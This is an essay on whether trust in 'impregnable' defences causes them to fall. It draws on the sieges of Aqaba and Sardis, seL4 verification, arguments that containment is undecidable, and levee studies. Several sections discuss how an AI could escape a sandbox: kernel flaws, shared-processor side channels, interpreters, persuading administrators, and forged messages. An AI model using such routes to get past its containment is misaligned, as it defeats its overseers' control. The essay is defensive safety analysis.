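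Kotthaus went to Aqaba to look for traces of the coastal guns shown in Lean's film, and compared the film with a British map made from aerial photographs in August 1916. Nothing matched, because Lean had filmed the scene on a beach in southern Spain. Kotthaus concludes that Aqaba had no coastal artillery at any time in the war, and quotes the naval historian Bernd Langensiepen, who also found none there. The only battery in the Turkish history's list of forces was at Maan. The lack of evidence for guns doesn't prove there were none, but other facts support the conclusion. Fifty sailors could hardly have landed unharmed in front of working coastal guns, and when the British government announced the captured equipment, it mentioned a single mountain gun, which the battalion from Maan had probably brought with it.

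The charge is based on a real event that happened elsewhere. Auda's horsemen galloped into an Ottoman force at Aba el Lissan. Scott Anderson's *The True Story of Lawrence of Arabia* (Smithsonian Magazine, 2014) places the site about 40 miles from the port. The last garrison surrendered outside the town after negotiations.

Writers exaggerated the defences long before the film. Robert Graves wrote in 1927 that the hills around Aqaba were "elaborately fortified for miles back", but Aldington says these fortifications never existed. In the early legend, even the land side was defended. Lowell Thomas, the American journalist who made Lawrence famous, called Kethira an outpost "guarding the only land approach to Akaba", in an account that History Moments (2022) reposted.

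### Which way the defences faced

Lawrence's own claim is about trenches and is more moderate than the film's. He writes that the main position at Khadra covered Aqaba well against a landing, that the enemy "had never imagined attack from the interior", and that of all their works "not one trench or post faced inland". He could see the layout of the defences for himself, but he gives no source for what Ottoman officers had thought.

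It also fits badly with other things in his book. The blockhouse and the posts down the road were on the landward side, and he expected heavy casualties in taking Kethira. When the Arabs reached Khadra, the 300 men in trenches that supposedly faced the wrong way held them up in what Lawrence calls "a deadlock". The Arabs had made a huge detour through the desert, but for the last 40 miles or so, from Aba el Lissan, they came down the garrison's supply road. Its officers almost certainly realised that troops could use it.

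The Turkish General Staff's history contradicts him. It says that the forces between Maan and Aqaba stood in three sectors to protect the port from a land attack, and it calls Khadra the last post guarding Aqaba on the landward side. This account also calls for some caution, because it appeared 61 years after the events and cites no order from 1917 in the pages that Kotthaus translates. Its writers may have inferred the purpose from the positions. Both accounts of Khadra can be partly right, because a post at the mouth of a gorge blocks the way in both directions, even if the men who dug its trenches expected an attack from the sea.

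Lawrence's account is hard to rely on for other points too. He lost most of his first draft in 1919 and rewrote it partly from memory. He says he crossed Sinai in 49 hours to bring the news to the British, but Aldington found that Lawrence's first report put his arrival a day later, which would make the journey 73 hours. Accounts also differ on whose idea the expedition was. Lawrence said the plan was his, while the historian George Antonius, relying on Arab sources including Feisal, credited Auda and described Lawrence as a volunteer who came along. Feisal had his own reasons to prefer that the credit go to an Arab. Faulkner, in the extract in The Archive, notes that nobody kept a written record of the discussions at Wejh and doubts that anyone will settle the question, though he thinks Lawrence's influence was decisive.

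Whoever devised the plan, Lawrence wanted credit for it, so he had a reason to present Aqaba as very strong and its defenders as unable to foresee the attack. Much of the English-language literature shares this bias because, as Erickson shows, it relies almost entirely on Lawrence and British records. A Smithsonian Magazine caption repeats without question his claim that the attack was unimagined.

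### What the Ottomans relied on

The people who called Aqaba impregnable, or nearly so, were on the attacking side, and they meant that it was strong against a landing. Others on that side disagreed, and Brémond and the War Committee both wanted to attempt one. Neither Lawrence's memoir nor the translated pages of the Turkish history contain any order, letter or report in which an Ottoman officer calls the port safe. The premise that people judged the position impossible to take therefore holds for Aqaba only in the sense that some Allied officers thought it close to impossible to take from the sea.

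The premise about surprise holds better. Like the Romans at Masada, the Arabs used a method their enemies knew, a desert raid with local allies. But while the Roman ramp rose in full view for weeks, the Arabs concealed where they were and where they were going. They relied on a route the Ottomans thought closed and on the tribes along it, some of whom the Ottomans still counted as friends, and they needed no feat of engineering.

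The wells are the most convincing sign of misplaced trust in the campaign. The Ottomans destroyed them, which shows that they had considered an approach from the desert, contrary to what Lawrence says. They then seem to have relied on the demolition without checking it, although Jefer was close enough to Maan for a patrol to look. This would count as complacency, but the defence they trusted was a recent demolition, not Aqaba's reputation. Lawrence is again the only source for what the garrison at Maan believed, though his account gets some support from the fact that he camped nearby for days without being attacked.

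The 300 men were too few to patrol 120 kilometres of road, but to guard both sides at Khadra they needed only to hold a narrow gorge. Their small number explains the thin line of posts at least as well as overconfidence does. Trenches facing inland would have required some digging, and a larger store of food would have made the outposts less dependent on the weekly caravan from Maan. Hunger and the lack of relief contributed more to the surrender than the direction of the trenches, so the food would probably have helped more. It is uncertain how much it would have helped. The Arab Bulletin, a British intelligence periodical, later reported that two Ottoman battalions and some hundreds of mounted men were back at Fuweilah but had made no attempt to advance on the port.

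The Arabs guarded Aqaba's landward side as soon as they took the port. Lawrence and Nasir planned a half-circle of four posts around the Maan highlands, with Auda's Howeitat holding much of it. The Ottomans could not have copied this just by moving soldiers, because it needed the loyalty of the local tribes, which they had lost by July 1917.

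## What it means to call a defence unbreakable

Lawrence praised Aqaba's natural strength but made an exception for a surprise attack from inland, and a fair judgement of Masada would have made an exception for an attack by a legion. The fall of the two places contradicts these judgements only if the exceptions are left out.

A defence is impregnable in the absolute sense if no possible attack would succeed, and in the relative sense if no attack within a threat model would succeed. A threat model specifies which attackers, resources, routes and periods of time the defence has to withstand. Any successful attack refutes an absolute claim, but it refutes a relative claim only if the attack was within the threat model, so a relative claim can remain true after the defence has fallen. A relative claim can also be trivial if the threat model is narrow. For example, a garden fence is impregnable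 if the threat model includes only people who can't climb. A relative claim is useful only if its threat model includes the likely attackers.

Removing a few words can turn a relative claim that a defence is unbreakable into an absolute one. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) study agent frameworks, the software that receives a model's requests and carries them out. They treat the model as a black box that may request any action the interface allows, and prove by computer that no sequence of requests can make one small framework, PocketFlow, break its safety policy. The model's intelligence and training make no difference, because the proof covers every request the model could send. Moon and Varshney conclude that an AI cannot leak its own weights or destroy files "through the containment layer", however capable it is. The quoted phrase limits the claim to that layer,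 and nobody has proved that an AI cannot do these things by any other route.

The paper acknowledges that the framework's verification assumes everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the modelled interface. A flaw in the underlying operating system or hardware could open another route. The paper gives the example of Copy Fail, a recently disclosed Linux kernel flaw that had existed for nearly a decade, and recommends running an ordinary sandbox underneath the verified framework.

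People can leave out qualifications like this without being dishonest. A one-line summary of a paper for managers may not have room for them, and a colleague who hears the summary will probably remember only that somebody proved the system safe.

### Reputation, assessment and who holds the belief

A defence's reputation is what people say about it, whereas an assessment records who tried to get through, by which methods, for how long and against which version. Masada had a reputation, but no assessment of it survives. A reputation may be accurate, but it has no date or threat model, so it is hard to tell when it has stopped being true. Assessments also go out of date, but a reader can compare the test conditions with present ones.

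The strength of a claim that a defence is unbreakable depends largely on who tested it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier has long remarked that anyone can design a security system that they cannot break themselves. A designer's failure to break a system shows only that it is beyond that designer's skill as an attacker. If a new model is better than its developers at finding flaws, their failed attempts to escape the sandbox are even weaker evidence that it is secure.

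Attempts by outsiders are better evidence. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, cite a study in which researchers tested many C compilers (programs that translate C code into machine instructions). By the developers' account, the researchers spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, and found none of the errors in its middle stages that they had found in every other compiler. The researchers had no stake in CompCert, and their method had found such errors elsewhere, so their failure to find any in CompCert is evidence that those errors are absent.

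The argument about complacency also depends on who believes the defence is unbreakable. The surviving praise of Masada and Aqaba comes from the winning side, so it does not show that the defenders were complacent. In an AI company, the belief that matters is that of whoever decides whether to add another barrier or run a dangerous test. An engineer who set up a sandbox may know exactly which connections it leaves open, while the researcher who schedules a hacking test in it has heard only that it is isolated. The researcher then relies on the sandbox's reputation, even though someone else at the company has an accurate assessment of it.

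### What the seL4 proofs cover

Formal verification is the most demanding way to assess software. Engineers write a mathematical specification of what a program should do, then prove that the code does exactly that for every possible input, whereas testing can find errors only in the cases somebody tries. Another program, called a proof assistant, checks each step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel cut down to the few functions that need full control of the machine. One of its jobs is to keep the programs on a computer apart. In 2009 its developers finished proving that its C code matches its specification. Later proofs extend this to the machine code on some processors. They also show that, if the system is set up correctly, one program cannot alter another's data, interfere with its resources or learn its secrets without permission.

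The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in its kernel's 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of use. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the proofs hold. The main ones are these:

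| What the proofs assume | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of low-level assembly code (on Arm processors) are correct | An ordinary programming error |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state | An ordinary programming error |
| The hardware works as the mathematical model predicts | A faulty chip, tampering, or a cosmic ray that changes memory |
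| Devices that can write directly to memory behave properly | A faulty driver that lets a device overwrite the kernel |
| For secrecy only: the model includes every channel through which information can leak | Timing, which the model leaves out |

Not every property is proved for every processor and set of options, and developers have found defects in unverified configurations, including the one for multicore processors. The security proofs also hold only if whoever builds the system sets the permissions properly. If a developer gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will correctly allow them to overwrite each other. This is a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a system open when its operators believe it is closed. In some configurations, a verified program sets the permissions from a written description, which removes one source of mistakes, but the description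 can still be wrong.

The last row of the table became important in 2018, when researchers disclosed a family of processor flaws, the best known being Spectre. Software designers had mostly assumed that a program could not learn what was in another program's memory if the processor's rules forbade it to read that memory. But programs on the same processor share internal parts such as caches, and *Guillotine* describes how traces left there can leak a hypervisor's information to the programs it supervises. A kernel could therefore leak information even if it followed its specification perfectly. A proof of secrecy was still mathematically valid, but it did not cover everything a real processor could reveal.

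The seL4 developers say that their secrecy proof does not cover timing, and warn that it is "easy to get carried away" with mathematical proof. They also argue that a complete list of assumptions is a great advantage, because people can then check a few specific points instead of thousands of lines of code. This seems right, provided someone checks them. Even the best-proved kernel is impregnable only in the relative sense, because its proof always rests on some assumption about the physical world.

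### The argument that containment is undecidable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that total containment is impossible in principle for a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. Their argument rests on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

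The argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligence runs a program $R$ on an input $D$, the state of the world. $R$ can carry out any computation that a computer can.
2. To contain it means to stop $R$ from acting if it would harm people, and to let it act otherwise.
3. Containment therefore needs a procedure, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, that always finishes and always gives the right answer.
4. For any program $T$ and input $I$, a programmer could write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then harms people. It causes harm exactly when $T$ stops.
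5. Applied to that new program, Harm would reveal whether $T$ stops. Since no procedure can do this for every $T$, Harm cannot exist, and neither can containment in the sense of step 2.

The reasoning is valid, but one premise, step 2, is weak. It requires a system that blocks everything harmful and permits everything harmless. A computer that is permanently switched off fails this test because it blocks harmless actions too. An ordinary sandbox removes a program's means of doing certain things, or stops the program when it tries, without trying to predict what it will do. The paper's title leaves out the definition on which the theorem depends, so a relative claim again becomes an absolute one, this time on the pessimists' side.

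Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, makes precise the difference between watching a program and predicting what it will do. He imagines a gatekeeper who must never let a program open a safe. The gatekeeper can catch every violation by running the program and watching it, but no set of rules backed by checkable evidence can certify in advance every program that will never open the safe. One of his examples searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture was still open when he wrote in November 2026, so nobody could certify the program, though a guard at the safe could still catch it if it tried to open the safe.

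But the guard has to recognise the forbidden act. A computer can recognise an attempt to open a network connection, but it has no comparable test for harm to people. The theorem is therefore a more serious obstacle to screening a superintelligence's advice than to keeping a program off the internet. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, suggest that a chatbot that talks somebody into a crime can be thought of as passing a dangerous program to a person, who then runs it. A sandbox cannot prevent that if its output can reach people.

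A second reply is that although the problem is undecidable in general, people can still prove that many individual programs, and whole families of them, are safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose starting from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties, which produces an infinite family of systems guaranteed to have them. A standard neural network, for instance, does a fixed amount of calculation for each input and always stops. If its inputs are $L$ bits long, there are $2^L$ of them, so in principle someone could check them all.

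That number is far too large in practice, so Melo and colleagues suggest a filter, a second program that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The guarantee then holds for any model that always stops, provided somebody can write the filter, which they admit is the main difficulty. Writing one is easy for a rule such as "the output must be a number between 0 and 1" but very hard for "the output must not harm anyone".

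Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to restricted systems. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty must be able to run any program and take in the state of the world, so restrictions would make it useless for its purpose. This may be true of the machine they have in mind, but then the dispute is about usefulness, and developers can choose how much generality to give up. The Linux kernel already does something similar with its eBPF verifier, which Pérez-Acle cites. The verifier admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some that are safe.

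Franco and Gershenson raise a better objection to Melo and colleagues. A language model stops after each step, but an agent repeats the steps in a loop, running programs between them, and the loop may never stop. They prove that no algorithm can always predict whether such an agent will run a dangerous program. A list of approved tools doesn't solve the problem if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the agent can give it the forbidden program as data. Combining agents that are each safe can also produce an unsafe system.

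The question becomes decidable for real computers, because their memory and time are limited, but answering it can still be hopelessly slow. Franco and Gershenson consider a verifier that can only observe an agent's choices. The agent remembers the last $L$ entries, each of which can take $B+1$ values, so in the worst case the verifier must look at $(B+1)^L + L - 1$ situations. With two possible values and a memory of 100 entries, this is about $10^{30}$. Reading the agent's code doesn't remove the difficulty in general, because the problem is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists expect that no fast method exists for such problems.

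*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds that certifying a property is decidable for one fixed finite system but not across all possible finite systems. This limits anyone who hopes for a universal safety certificate, but a developer with one sandbox to defend doesn't need such a certificate.

These results all concern the worst case. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which only 1.6 per cent ever performed the forbidden operation. Among the longest of those, a test of 8 steps missed 30 per cent, a test of 32 steps missed very few, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. But every checker that was faster than running the program to its time limit misjudged the program written to deceive it. Random programs are a poor model of what an AI system would write, so the low error rate can't be applied to sandboxes.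 Still, the experiment shows that undecidability alone gives no estimate of how often a checker will fail.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero, and they observe that people run billions of programs every day with no proof that any of them is safe. Their theorem shows that no containment method can be guaranteed to work against every program, but it gives no reason to think that a specific, restricted containment layer will fail.

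### Limits on any attacker, and isolation in hardware

The opposite mistake is to credit the attacker with unlimited powers. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise their RAND report on defending against a superintelligence. They argue that even such an attacker would have to obey physics, information theory and the limits of computation, and that engineers can base safeguards on those limits. Their claim is a modest hypothesis. They expect good safeguards to make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to detect, but they say that perfect containment may never exist.

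The main illustration is a secret message from Alice to Bob, which an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, the defenders move their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt stronger codes. Finally they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, every message of that length is equally compatible with what AIvan intercepts, so no amount of intelligence or computing power would help. This is about as close to unbreakable as a defence gets, but only against an attacker who has nothing except the intercepted text. AIvan could still steal the key or persuade Bob to reveal the message.

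*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects to the safeguards that the RAND report recommends because the Stuxnet malware crossed an air gap and people can be manipulated into defeating shielding and encryption. These failures show that an attacker can often get around a barrier that it could never break through, and that human attackers already do so. The failures do not refute the argument from physics, because Stuxnet broke no physical law.

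A defence that relies on a hard computational problem can be less secure than it looks. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that complexity theory mostly concerns methods that solve every instance of a problem. A problem can be intractable in general while some instances have a regularity that makes them easy, and an attacker needs to solve only the instance it faces. So a hard problem is a good basis for a defence only if engineers also have reason to think their own instances are hard. The one-time pad doesn't have this weakness, because its security doesn't depend on how much the attacker can compute.

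*Guillotine* tries to enforce some of these assumptions in hardware. The 2018 flaws arose because a supervisor and the programs it supervised shared parts of one processor, so Mickens and colleagues propose giving each its own cores. The model's cores would have no wires leading to the supervisor's memory. To use a network or a disk, the model would write a request into a small shared area of memory, and a supervising core would read it and decide whether to carry it out. The supervising software would be simple enough to verify formally, as seL4 was.

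If the system detected misbehaviour, it could restrict the model, cut off its connections or switch everything off. It could also physically damage the cables or, as a last resort, destroy the building's equipment by fire or flood. Relaxing the restrictions would need the agreement of five of the seven administrators, and tightening them would need only three. If each administrator independently had a 10 per cent chance of being persuaded to relax them, the chance that at least five would agree would be about one in 5,700. But their decisions may not be independent, since one convincing forged message might fool all seven.

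The design is still a proposal, and its threat model is narrower than its dramatic safeguards suggest. The attacker is a deployed model that has finished training, so misbehaviour during training is out of scope. The design relies on a trusted detector to decide what counts as misbehaviour, but the paper does not specify how the detector works. The model can also still reach the outside through the shared memory, and a supervisor that acts on the model's requests is exposed in much the same way as the package service in OpenAI's sandbox. Separate hardware would close the leaks that come from sharing a processor, but it would not ensure that the supervisor judges requests correctly. The undecidability results suggest that the supervisor will have to refuse some harmless requests.

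### Layers and repeated attempts

Even a small proportion of common-cause failures can undo most of the benefit of extra layers. Suppose that each of three independent layers fails in one trial out of 100. The chance that all three fail in the same trial is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a single fault that opens all three, such as a flaw in a shared kernel. That fault occurs in $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$ of trials, or one in a thousand. The other failures, at 0.009 for each layer, coincide less than once in a million trials and add almost nothing. All three layers therefore fail together about a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent, although each layer fails no more often than before. A fourth layer with the same flaw would leave the rate at about one in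 a thousand. The shared fault would have to cause only one in 10,000 of each layer's failures to matter no more than coincidence does.

The earlier formula, $1-(1-p)^n$, shows how the remaining risk grows with repeated attempts. The table gives the results for the three-layer examples and for a value of $p$ between them.

| Chance of a breach per attempt | After 1,000 attempts | After 100,000 attempts |
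|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (three layers with a shared fault) | 63% | Practically certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (three independent layers) | 0.1% | 10% |

To keep the risk below 1 per cent over 100,000 attempts, a defence would need a failure rate of about one in ten million.

The formula can exaggerate the danger because it treats every attempt as independent, whereas software usually responds to the same command in the same way. If there is a one in 100,000 chance that a certain flaw exists, and any attempt would exploit it if it did, then 100,000 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Real attempts fall between these two extremes, since varied attempts explore different possible flaws. A valid proof reduces $p$ to zero for every attack within its threat model, so repetition helps the attacker only by giving it more opportunities to find a false assumption.

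Without a proof, developers have to estimate $p$ from experience, and a record without breaches is weaker evidence than it may seem. If 100,000 independent attempts have all failed, developers can be 95 per cent confident only that the breach rate is below about 3 in 100,000. If the true rate is just under that limit, the next 100,000 attempts still have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one breach. The estimate also applies only to attempts like the ones already made, and a new model may make different ones.

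## Whether trust in strong defences causes their fall

People may stop checking a defence, or put off repairing it, because it has gone a long time without a breach. The argument from Masada and Aqaba requires that trust caused an omission like these, and that the omission caused the fall.

Defenders are complacent when they skip a further precaution within their means because they trust the defence to hold. One can test for this by asking whether a defender who doubted the defence would have taken such a precaution. If so, and the real defender took none, trust was probably the reason. The test does not show whether the precaution would have worked. Some complacent garrisons are never attacked, and others fall to armies that no precaution could have stopped.

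The test is easier to apply when there are written warnings. Historians of ancient sieges rarely have them, but OpenAI's 2026 incident includes some that its staff did not act on.

### Other reasons for an unguarded wall

A garrison cannot post a sentry on a goat path it has never heard of. General doubts about the walls would not have revealed where the path was, but they might have led the commander to send somebody to look. If a day's walk around the hill would have been enough to find the path, the search was an easy precaution and ignorance is a poor excuse. Ignorance is a better excuse if only a few shepherds knew the way and had no reason to tell the garrison.

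A commander may also leave one stretch of wall undefended because another needs the men more. According to *Polybius's Views on Sieges and Siege Craft* (Teytelbaum 2019), the fourth-century BCE Greek military writer Aeneas Tacticus thought that a garrison had too few men to defend the whole circuit of its walls, and advised commanders to concentrate them where the walls were most vulnerable. In 209 BCE the Roman general Scipio took New Carthage, in Spain, partly by attacking a stretch of wall beside a lagoon where there were no soldiers at the time. Teytelbaum argues that the garrison had already lost its best men in a sortie, and that this loss encouraged the Romans to attack several sectors at once. The wall by the lagoon was probably undefended more because of those losses than because the garrison trusted the water to protect it.

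Even so, a strong stretch usually deserves some guarding if the attacker can watch the defenders' habits. Suppose a fort has one patrol and two ways in, a gate and a cliff. An attack on the gate succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the patrol is at the cliff, and 10 per cent of the time if it is at the gate. An attack up the cliff succeeds 30 per cent of the time if the patrol is at the gate, and never if it is at the cliff. If the patrol always stands at the gate, an attacker who notices will climb the cliff and succeed 30 per cent of the time.

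Now let the patrol spend a share $q$ of its time at the gate and the rest at the cliff, at hours the attacker cannot predict. An attack on the gate then succeeds with probability

$$0.9(1-q) + 0.1q = 0.9 - 0.8q,$$

and an attack up the cliff with probability $0.3q$. The two are equal when $q = 0.9/1.1$, or about 82 per cent, and each attack then succeeds about 25 per cent of the time. The commander should therefore send the patrol to the cliff for nearly a fifth of its hours. The difficulty of the climb justifies guarding the cliff less than the gate, but only a commander who thought the climb impossible would never guard it.

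Sometimes a defender has nothing useful left to do. The rebels at Masada were close to that position once Silva had arrived, and doubting their walls would have frightened them more without making them much safer.

### The two captures of Sardis

Sardis, the capital of the kingdom of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, had a citadel on a steep hill. Cyrus of Persia besieged it in about 547 BCE. According to Herodotus (translated 1920), Cyrus offered a reward on the fourteenth day to the first man over the wall, but a general assault failed. A soldier called Hyroeades then climbed a part of the citadel where the Lydians had posted no guard, "since no one feared that it could be taken" from there. He had seen a Lydian climb down the cliff the day before to fetch a fallen helmet. Other Persians followed him, and the city fell. Herodotus adds that an early king, Meles, had carried a lion cub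 round the walls after seers said this would make them impregnable, but had left out this stretch because it was so steep.

More than three centuries later another army took Sardis in much the same way. A rebel named Achaeus had proclaimed himself king, and his cousin Antiochus III, ruler of the Seleucid empire, besieged him there. Mark (2022), in *Polybius' Capture of Achaeus and Fall of Sardis*, dates the siege to 215–213 BCE. The Greek historian Polybius, in *The Histories* (translated 1923), uses the episode to state a general rule, which he says Lagoras, a Cretan officer in Antiochus's army, had learned from experience. The rule is that "the strongest cities are those which most easily fall", because their inhabitants rely on the strength of the place and neglect to keep guard. Lagoras had also noticed that such cities usually fall at their strongest points, where the enemy is thought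 to have no hope.

The siege had lasted more than a year when Lagoras began to study a wall that ran along a precipice called the Saw, between the citadel and the town. The defenders threw corpses and the entrails of dead horses and mules into the ravine, and vultures came to feed. After eating, the birds settled on the cliffs and the wall. From this Lagoras concluded that nobody was guarding the wall. He went at night to look for places where ladders would stand, then took his plan to the king.

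Lagoras and two other officers chose 15 strong men to carry ladders and climb with them. Thirty more were to hide near the closest gate and cut through it from outside while the climbers cut from within, and 2,000 were to follow. To explain the preparations, they spread a story that enemy reinforcements were about to slip into the city. The men climbed at dawn. An overhanging rock hid them from the town and the citadel, but Antiochus's whole army could see them and grew so excited that he attacked a gate on the far side of the city as a distraction. Aribazus, who commanded the town, sent troops out to fight there. The 2,000 were inside before anyone understood what was happening.

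Sardis fits the thesis about complacency much better than Masada or Aqaba does. The place where the attack came needed only a few sentries, and the garrison posted none there, though it had enough men to send a force out of another gate that same morning. A sentry who looked over the edge would probably have stopped the attack, since 18 men on two ladders are easy to throw back. At Masada, the Romans spent weeks building in full view on the side that Herod had fortified, and at Aqaba a shortage of men explains the thin defences about as well as overconfidence does.

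The evidence still has weak points. The vultures show that the wall was empty but don't explain why. Polybius was born around the end of the third century, so he relied on others for Lagoras's thoughts and the defenders' reasons. He also writes that "the watch was withdrawing from this spot" at daybreak, when the climbers were in place. If he means the garrison's watch, the defenders did guard the wall at night and left it bare only by day, which is a smaller lapse. Teytelbaum notes that Polybius's moral was widespread in antiquity, and that both Herodotus and Xenophon attached it to Cyrus's capture of Sardis. A writer who knew those stories may have been quick to see the same cause again, so the two captures are not entirely independent evidence.

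The besiegers, too, believed Sardis was strong. They had given up hope of storming it and meant to starve it out, so its reputation protected the city from serious assault for over a year. Achaeus held out in the citadel after the town was lost, and Antiochus captured him only through betrayal. Mark warns that the line calling Sardis "the strongest place in the world" is almost always quoted out of context.

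Other sieges show that neglect and defeat are only loosely connected. Polybius describes 26 sieges in detail, by Teytelbaum's count, and the attackers won 19 of them, ten without siege techniques such as rams and towers. Not all of those ten support Lagoras's rule, because they include captures by treachery and trickery as well as by surprise. Hannibal took Tarentum in 212 BCE with help from citizens who were tired of Roman rule. Psophis, a city with formidable fortifications, fell to Philip V of Macedon because its defenders ran short of missiles. At Aegirum, in 220 BCE, the guards at the gate were drunk, as negligent as anyone at Sardis, and the Aetolians broke into the city, but the inhabitants fought well and drove them out.

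### Behind the levees

Researchers can measure whether trust in flood defences makes people less careful, which ancient historians could only assert about the defences they described, because some people live behind a levee (an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it) and their neighbours don't. Since the geographer Gilbert White described it in 1945, researchers have studied a "levee effect", in which protection encourages people to build on the floodplain and to prepare less for floods. *Living behind the Launceston levee* (2022), an article on an Australian community survey, quotes official guidance that people "incorrectly assume" such measures have eliminated the risk.

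There is fairly good evidence that levees encourage building. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compared housing development in American areas before and after they received levees with development in areas that had none. New levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50 per cent, and the effect lasted for decades, though it weakened with time. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) followed neighbourhoods on either side of the boundaries of protected land for decades after the Flood Control Act of 1936. House prices rose behind the levees, but population density rose in some statistical models and fell in others, so the study doesn't clearly show that protected areas became more crowded.

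People may build more behind a levee without being complacent, because the land there really is safer in most years. They may also expect to be rescued. Ouazad and Kahn begin with a 1977 argument by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. If a government will protect houses once they exist, sensible people will build on a floodplain, even though everyone would have been better off if nobody had. These settlers trust the government to protect them later, and they may be right to do so.

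Rules can also remove a precaution. Longenecker's doctoral thesis on eight American cities, *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses* (2019), associates levees with a greater value of housing at risk of flooding. It also finds that once the authorities accredit a levee, homes behind it no longer have to carry flood insurance. The officials who wrote that rule trusted accredited levees, but a household that then drops its policy may never have formed an opinion about the levee.

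*Insurance, Public Assistance, and Household Flood Risk Reduction* (Hanger, Linnerooth-Bayer and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to measuring caution itself. It used telephone interviews with 1,849 people in flood-prone parts of Austria, England and Romania. Large-scale flood protection was associated with lower household preparedness in Austria and England, but not in Romania. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which came first, and people protected by a dam have less reason to prepare. To show complacency, a study would have to find that they prepared less than the remaining risk justified.

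Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, compared flood death rates in four areas along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. In the 2017 floods, three people per 100,000 died in the protected rural area and one per 100,000 in the unprotected one. In the towns, the rate was two per 100,000 where the levees were stronger and one where they were weaker. Similar shares of the protected and unprotected land had flooded. Ferdous and colleagues suggest complacency as part of the explanation, but they did not measure preparedness, and they advise caution because the areas differ in literacy and other ways. With the populations they give, these rates come to about nine deaths across all four areas, so two or three deaths more or fewer could erase the difference.

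### Studies that find no loss of caution

Insurance gives people another reason to take less care, because someone else will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Hudson, Botzen and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets*, looked for it in German and American survey data with four statistical models and found none. Hanger and colleagues found that insured households had taken more precautions than uninsured ones, and that the prospect of public compensation was not associated with fewer precautions.

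Cautious people may both buy insurance and protect their homes, so a single survey could miss it if insurance makes people less careful. Hudson and Berghäuser (2022), in *Investigating moral hazard and property-level flood resilience measures through panel data*, therefore followed the same people over time. They began with 1,652 German households that had suffered flood damage in 2013 and interviewed them 9, 18 and 45 months afterwards. Only 227 took part in all three rounds. Among these there was no overall sign that insurance made people less careful, and insured households still tended to have more protective measures. Hudson and Berghäuser also review laboratory experiments in which moral hazard appeared when people bore little of the loss themselves, but not when they bore a lot.

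These results count against a general law that people drop their guard whenever something protects them. But insurance, unlike a wall, doesn't stop a policyholder's house from flooding, and that had recently happened to everyone in the German panel. The garrison at Sardis had gone a year without a serious assault, which may be more likely to make people careless.

Where protection does reduce caution, the added risk usually cancels only part of the benefit. According to a study reported by UC Davis, levees in the Sny Island district on the Mississippi prevent 51 million dollars of flood damage a year, although the damage when they fail can be far worse than if they had never been built. If a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 10 to 1 per cent, and the people behind it build until a flood would destroy three times as much, the expected yearly loss still falls by 70 per cent. The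 property at risk would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit.

For Lagoras's rule that the strongest cities fall most easily to hold, carelessness would have to weaken those cities more than their walls and cliffs protected them. None of the flood studies found an effect that large as a general pattern.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Psychologists have produced clearer evidence by studying people who monitor automated equipment, because they can control the equipment's reliability in a laboratory. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system occasionally missed a fault, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. They caught about a third of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82 per cent when its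 reliability went up and down every ten minutes.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a similar simulation to compare people with and without a computer aid, all of whom had the same accurate instruments. People with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, while people without it missed about 3 per cent of the same events. The aid was meant as an extra check, but many people used it instead of looking at the instruments. They did worse on these events than people with no aid, which is the pattern Lagoras described, though the comparison leaves out the events that the aid reported correctly.

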